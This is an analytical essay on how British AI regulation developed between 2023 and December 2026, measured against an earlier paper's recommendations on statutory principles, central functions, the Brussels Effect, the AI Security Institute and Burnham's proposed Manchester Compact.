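If these predictions are right, Britain is freest to set its own rules in the areas that have the least to regulate. Lenient British rules for an international recruitment platform would achieve little, because the platform would follow the EU's stricter rules anyway. Roberts and his co-authors saw two ways Britain could still have influence. The EU had given little guidance on its voluntary codes, so British work on assurance could supply the criteria for good practice. And because the AI Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards, which companies help to write, British companies could also have some influence over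 the rules for high-risk systems.

It is too early to test the prediction about high-risk platforms. The EU had planned to apply most of its high-risk rules from 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into products a year later. It postponed both in the Digital Omnibus, published on 24 July 2026, so companies have not yet had to decide whether to follow these rules worldwide.

Some early evidence supports this for products. The Cabinet Office expects most machinery suppliers in the UK to comply with the EU's AI requirements as part of their normal business, because they mainly deal with the EU. Officials made this forecast after consulting businesses, but it is not a record of what companies have done. Machinery makers may also depend on the EU more than other companies that use AI.

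The second step has also begun. The UK government intends to align Great Britain's machinery rules with the EU's Machinery Regulation, after what it called "overwhelming stakeholder support". This fits most of the theory, since the industry wants one set of rules and the government agrees. But ministers limited the commitment to the regulation as the EU passed it in 2023, and have promised only to consider the AI requirements that the EU is adding.

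The EU has moved a little closer to Britain. It put the AI requirements for machinery into machinery law, a choice officials call a "sectoral approach", which resembles the British preference for working through existing rules. This would count as British leadership only if the EU had copied the idea from Britain, but the official explanation is that businesses did not want two overlapping sets of rules. British officials heard the same complaint at meetings in Belfast.

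The Brussels Effect has therefore started to apply to AI built into products, where Roberts and co-authors thought it probable. The delays have also given Britain more time before it feels the effect elsewhere.

### A "Transatlantic effect"

Roberts and colleagues thought the pressure on Britain could grow if the United States aligned its AI policy with the EU's. The two had agreed a joint roadmap on AI through the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, an early step towards common methods for measuring and managing AI's risks. If companies operating in Britain followed EU-US policies, Britain's lighter rules would become "effectively obsolete" for several types of AI.

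Britain had no seat on the council, and in early 2023 the Biden administration rebuffed its request for closer cooperation on technology. In *The AI Gambit* (October 2024), Kaleka still counted this exclusion among the weaknesses of British policy.

The prediction was fairly weak even when the paper appeared. A common way of measuring risk does not oblige any company to reduce it, and Roberts and his co-authors noted that a bill on algorithmic accountability was making little progress in Congress. The political basis for the prediction then largely disappeared. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on returning to office in January 2025. The following month, at an AI summit in Paris, Vice-President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation of AI and criticised the EU's technology laws.

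This limit did not hold Britain back. American companies may still follow EU rules abroad when it suits them, but they do so because the EU market is large, and this requires no agreement between Washington and Brussels.

### The size of the assurance market

Roberts and colleagues also doubted that Britain alone was large enough to sustain the market in independent AI audits that the CDEI had planned. Companies would invest in auditing only if there was demand in larger markets too. In 2023 it was unclear which systems would need an outside audit under EU law. In the US, companies could mostly choose whether to have audits, although a few local governments, including New York City, had begun to require them.

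The EU's later decisions on machinery help auditors only to a limited extent. A manufacturer does not need an outside assessment just because a machine contains AI. Some types of machine always need one, but for others the manufacturer can assess the machine itself if it has followed the relevant official standard. Some manufacturers will therefore be able to meet the EU's AI requirements without paying an auditor.

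The UK's science department estimated in November 2024 that 524 firms in Britain supplied AI assurance and added about £1 billion to the economy. Only 84 specialised in it. The estimate shows that Britain has a market for AI assurance, but not that specialist auditors could survive on British customers alone, which Roberts and co-authors doubted.

Technical standards may offer Britain a better route to influence, because they do not depend on the size of its market. Until the EU has AI standards written for machinery, manufacturers can use the general standards for the AI Act to show that they comply. Whoever writes those standards partly decides what the law means for a factory in Germany or Northern Ireland. In July 2025, international bodies also published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for organisations that audit AI management systems. British companies can use it to sell audits abroad, but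 British ideas did not necessarily shape it. The paper's warning about market size therefore still applies, and Britain has yet to show that other countries want its model of assurance.

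## The recommendations and what governments did, May 2023 to December 2026

### What the paper asked for

Roberts and colleagues ended with advice for ministers and regulators. They did not ask for a British AI Act or a new AI regulator. Their recommendations were:

- Put the White Paper's five principles on a statutory footing immediately, so that regulators would have to treat AI as a priority.
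- Publish a timetable and a budget for the central functions, possibly by repurposing and expanding the CDEI, which already had the foundations for many of them.
- Have regulators clarify how existing law covers large language models and other general-purpose AI. They should also consider whether they have enough power and coordination to deal with it, or whether Britain needs new rules for the technology. The DRCF should lead this work.
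- Explore an Interministerial Group on Digital Governance, where ministers from the four nations would regularly discuss AI, look for overlapping or inconsistent rules and share good practice.
- Present Britain abroad as an agile regulator that can fill the gaps left by more rigid systems, for example through sandboxes and standards for AI assurance, and repair its strained ties with the EU.

Two of the authors had already argued for the first recommendation on 4 April 2023, six days after the White Paper came out. Roberts and Floridi (2023), in *AI regulation in the UK*, called the legal duty the minimum the government should do and saw "no justifiable reason to delay", especially as the White Paper was a year late. They warned that if Britain left its rules vague, guidance from elsewhere, including the EU, would fill the gap.

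A statutory footing probably would not have given regulators the "enhanced powers" claimed in both texts. The planned duty would not have let the ICO inspect a model before release or let the equality regulator fine anyone, though it might have helped regulators justify spending staff time on AI. Addressing the paper's concerns about general-purpose AI would have required stronger powers, and the paper asked regulators to work out which ones they needed.

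Choosing the DRCF to lead that work also had a drawback, because the forum has only four members and they do not include the medicines regulator or the equality regulator.

### Sunak: a summit and an institute, but no new duty

Rishi Sunak, prime minister until July 2024, focused on the most capable AI models, for which the White Paper had mostly proposed monitoring. On 1 and 2 November 2023 the government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Several leading companies agreed to let governments test new models before release, although no law required them to.

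Sunak also launched the AI Safety Institute, a government body that would do this testing. It grew out of a taskforce that ministers had announced in April 2023 with £100 million in funding. Roberts and his co-authors had not recommended such a body. They had focused on regulators, who write and enforce rules, whereas the institute's staff study models and have no power over the companies that make them. Even so, the institute came close to the leadership they hoped for, because it was a new British idea that other countries copied. The United States announced its own institute the same week, and Japan and Singapore soon followed.

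Sunak explained the lack of legislation in a speech a week before the summit. He argued that the government should not rush to regulate because nobody could write sensible laws for a technology they did not yet fully understand. The state first had to build its own expertise, he said. The Commons science committee had taken the opposite view in August 2023. It asked for a narrow AI bill in that autumn's King's Speech, the government's list of planned laws, and warned that other countries would otherwise set the standards. The paper raises a similar concern about Britain becoming a follower. The King's Speech contained no such bill.

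The government published its response to the White Paper consultation on 6 February 2024. Ministers again declined to introduce the duty straight away. They asked leading regulators to explain by the end of April how they were applying the principles, and gave regulators £10 million for skills and tools. Many regulators had to share this money, which was the same amount as the regulators' fund of 2018, before large language models were in wide use.

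Ministers had also started to build the central function as a team in the science department. This followed part of the paper's second recommendation, but without expanding the CDEI.

In the response, ministers also conceded that every country would eventually need to legislate on AI. They said they might do so for the most capable general-purpose models, but only if they concluded that voluntary measures and existing legal powers were not enough and could find a targeted rule that would not unduly hold back innovation or competition. These conditions were reasonable, but ministers set no date for deciding whether AI companies had met their voluntary commitments.

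Regulators meanwhile did some of what the paper had asked for. During 2024 the ICO consulted on how data protection law applies to generative AI, including whether a developer may collect personal data from the web to train a model. In April 2024 the DRCF opened a pilot advice service, the AI and Digital Hub, where a company could put a question to all four member regulators at once. The Hub helped companies with particular products but did not address whether Britain needs new law.

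### Starmer: a promised law and a new name

Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. Keir Starmer's first King's Speech, on 17 July, repeated the aim more cautiously and named no bill. The promise would have put obligations on developers, whereas the paper's main remedy was to make existing regulators apply a set of principles.

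The government kept delaying the bill. By June 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, was planning a broader one for the next session of Parliament, covering copyright as well as safety. This added a bitter dispute over whether companies may train AI on books and music without permission. According to press reports in early 2025, ministers also delayed the bill because they did not want to deter AI companies or diverge from the new Trump administration.

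Britain's diplomacy changed too. In November 2023 it had gathered signatures for a declaration on AI at its own summit at Bletchley Park. At the Paris summit in February 2025, around 60 countries, including China and India, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but Britain and the United States did not. British officials said that the text was not practical enough about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

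Days after the summit, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and serious crime, not bias. Roberts and his co-authors had judged British policy partly by whether it protected fundamental rights, and for them this change made the country's best-known AI body less valuable. Existing regulators remained responsible for dealing with discrimination by AI, but their powers had not grown.

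Britain followed the paper's international advice more closely in its relations with the EU. It rejoined Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, under Sunak in January 2024, and in May 2025 Starmer hosted the first UK-EU summit since Brexit. Ministers also stayed interested in sandboxes. In October 2025 they proposed an "AI Growth Lab", in which companies could test AI products while regulators temporarily relaxed some rules. This went further than the sandboxes Roberts and colleagues had praised, where companies get advice on how to comply with existing law.

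### Burnham: pressure for a bill

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. His government disbanded the science department, which had housed the central function, and soon came under pressure in the Lords to explain its strategy and funding for AI (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*). Kanishka Narayan, previously a junior minister, became Minister for AI on 20 July, with a seat at Cabinet meetings. A new AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, reports directly to the prime minister.

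*An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in September 2026 peers asked for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, an "AI kill switch". On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), described the law as "patchy and confused" and found that no single body coordinated the regulation of AI. More than three years after the White Paper, the central functions had evidently not solved the coordination problem the government designed them to address.

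The committee also objected that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses that use their models. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) proposes a law that would sort AI systems by risk, ban some uses and require advance approval for others. Everyone in the supply chain would have to check for threats to human rights, with duties that depend on their role. One independent statutory body would take complaints, write codes of practice and punish offenders. Much of this resembles the EU's AI Act, the model the White Paper had rejected.

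Ministers moved first on cyber security. Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 12 October, in the statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that the government was considering additions to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords. The bill protects essential services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water. Narayan wanted it to cover AI-enabled attacks and the loss of control over AI systems, for instance by having organisations report near misses.

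In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published the same day, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told AI companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." The second remark was a request, because the government had no general power to stop a release.

A week later the government tabled an amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it was meant to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would set out the details later in secondary legislation (rules they make under an Act), after consulting industry.

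Smith (2026) read the clause much more broadly in a critical opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. In Smith's reading, a developer anywhere in the world could count as a critical supplier under the bill if an energy company used its AI model. The government could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and impose sanctions if it refused. Smith complained that Parliament would have barely one day to examine this.

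The two accounts are compatible, since a government can describe a modest purpose and still take wide powers to achieve it. On Smith's reading, the clause would extend the sector-led approach in a way that Roberts and co-authors did not consider. The law would cover a developer because it supplies a regulated service, such as a power company. A model that no essential service used would presumably not be covered. At the end of November the clause was not yet law, and ministers were still promising to pass the bill.

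On 18 November a second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, added to the pressure with *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. Ministers have no statutory right of access to models and no power to restrict or halt their deployment, and companies have no general duty to report incidents. The committee praised the AI Security Institute but pointed out that it "is not a regulator". Cooperation is voluntary, so a company can decline to hand over a model before release, or release it even if the institute's staff disagree with the company's safety assessment.

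Narayan's October statement gives some support to that concern. Ministers had spent several weeks negotiating with AI companies and the US government "to retain access" to new models for the institute. They succeeded, and the institute's scientists were testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But ministers would not have needed to negotiate if the law had guaranteed access.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November Burnham proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives its four "guardrails":

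- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham's main fear was that AI would soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. The AI Security Institute had briefed the prime minister in a letter, published that day at his request. In it, the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

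Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI and said the Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defence, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. That is far more than the £10 million for regulators in 2024, although only part of it will pay for work on AI models.

The compact fits the paper's advice to lead by working with other governments. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, described Burnham in September as offering Britain as an "honest broker". But Burnham was asking other countries to agree that independent experts should check developers, which British law did not yet require. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British bill. There is a case for this order, since most leading developers are abroad and would find a shared standard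 harder to avoid. But a G20 agreement needs the consent of governments with very different views on AI, so it could take a long time.

Successive governments have given different reasons for the same delay. Sunak wanted to understand the technology first, Starmer's ministers reportedly wanted to stay close to Washington, and Burnham wants an international agreement. Sunak's reason has weakened the most, because the government now employs more than 100 technical specialists at the AI Security Institute, and they have told it that the risks are serious.

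### Sector regulators or a regulator for developers

Roberts and colleagues wanted to strengthen Britain's existing regulators and left open whether general-purpose AI needed its own law. In July 2025, in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie and colleagues proposed a flexible, principles-based regulator to oversee the development of the most advanced AI. Existing regulators would still deal with AI in their own sectors, so the disagreement is just about whether the developers of the most powerful models need a separate regulator.

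The answer depends largely on where the danger arises. A developer can use a powerful new model internally, for example to write code or do research, before anyone else has access to it. The business committee lists weak controls on this internal use as one of its ten gaps. Health and finance regulators would have no reason to examine it, even if they had a legal duty to consider five principles, so Ritchie and colleagues have the better argument on this point.

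The paper's objections to a dedicated AI regulator are also weaker against their plan. A regulator for a handful of developers would leave the existing regulators in place, so Britain would lose little of the expertise and variety that Roberts and his co-authors wanted to keep. The objections apply more strongly to the human rights committee's proposal for one body to oversee AI harms across the whole economy.

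A harder problem for any British regulator is that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models outside British jurisdiction, as the business committee acknowledges. A regulator could set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but a company might then release it late or not at all. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. The higher EU figure suggests that stricter rules may delay or prevent some releases. But Britain had no law on frontier AI that could explain its delays, and other rules or commercial decisions may account for some of those in the EU.

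The business committee proposes combining several measures, including targeted laws, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and an international convention. This combination is more realistic than relying on the G20 alone, because Britain could at least require incident reports from companies that do business there while the talks continue.

### Which recommendations governments adopted

| Recommendation | Result by December 2026 | Main reason for the judgement |
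|---|---|---|
| Put the five principles on a statutory footing | Not adopted | Ministers put off the duty in 2024, and later plans for legislation dealt with developers and cyber security instead |
| Fund and schedule the central functions | Partly adopted | Ministers set up a team, but the Joint Committee on Human Rights still found no single coordinating body |
| Have regulators clarify existing law, led by the DRCF | Partly adopted | The ICO and others did so for their own areas, but MPs and peers took up the question of new law |
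| Create a four-nation ministerial group | Unconfirmed | No clear evidence that the group exists |
| Act as an agile regulator and repair ties with the EU | Largely adopted | Britain pioneered state testing of AI models, continued with sandboxes and improved relations with the EU |

The four-nation group would have been fairly easy to create, because the UK and devolved governments already had interministerial groups on other subjects. Neither Narayan's October statement nor Burnham's November announcement mentions one for AI or digital policy, though one may still exist. Burnham's new Cabinet committee is not a substitute, because the devolved governments have no seats on Cabinet committees.
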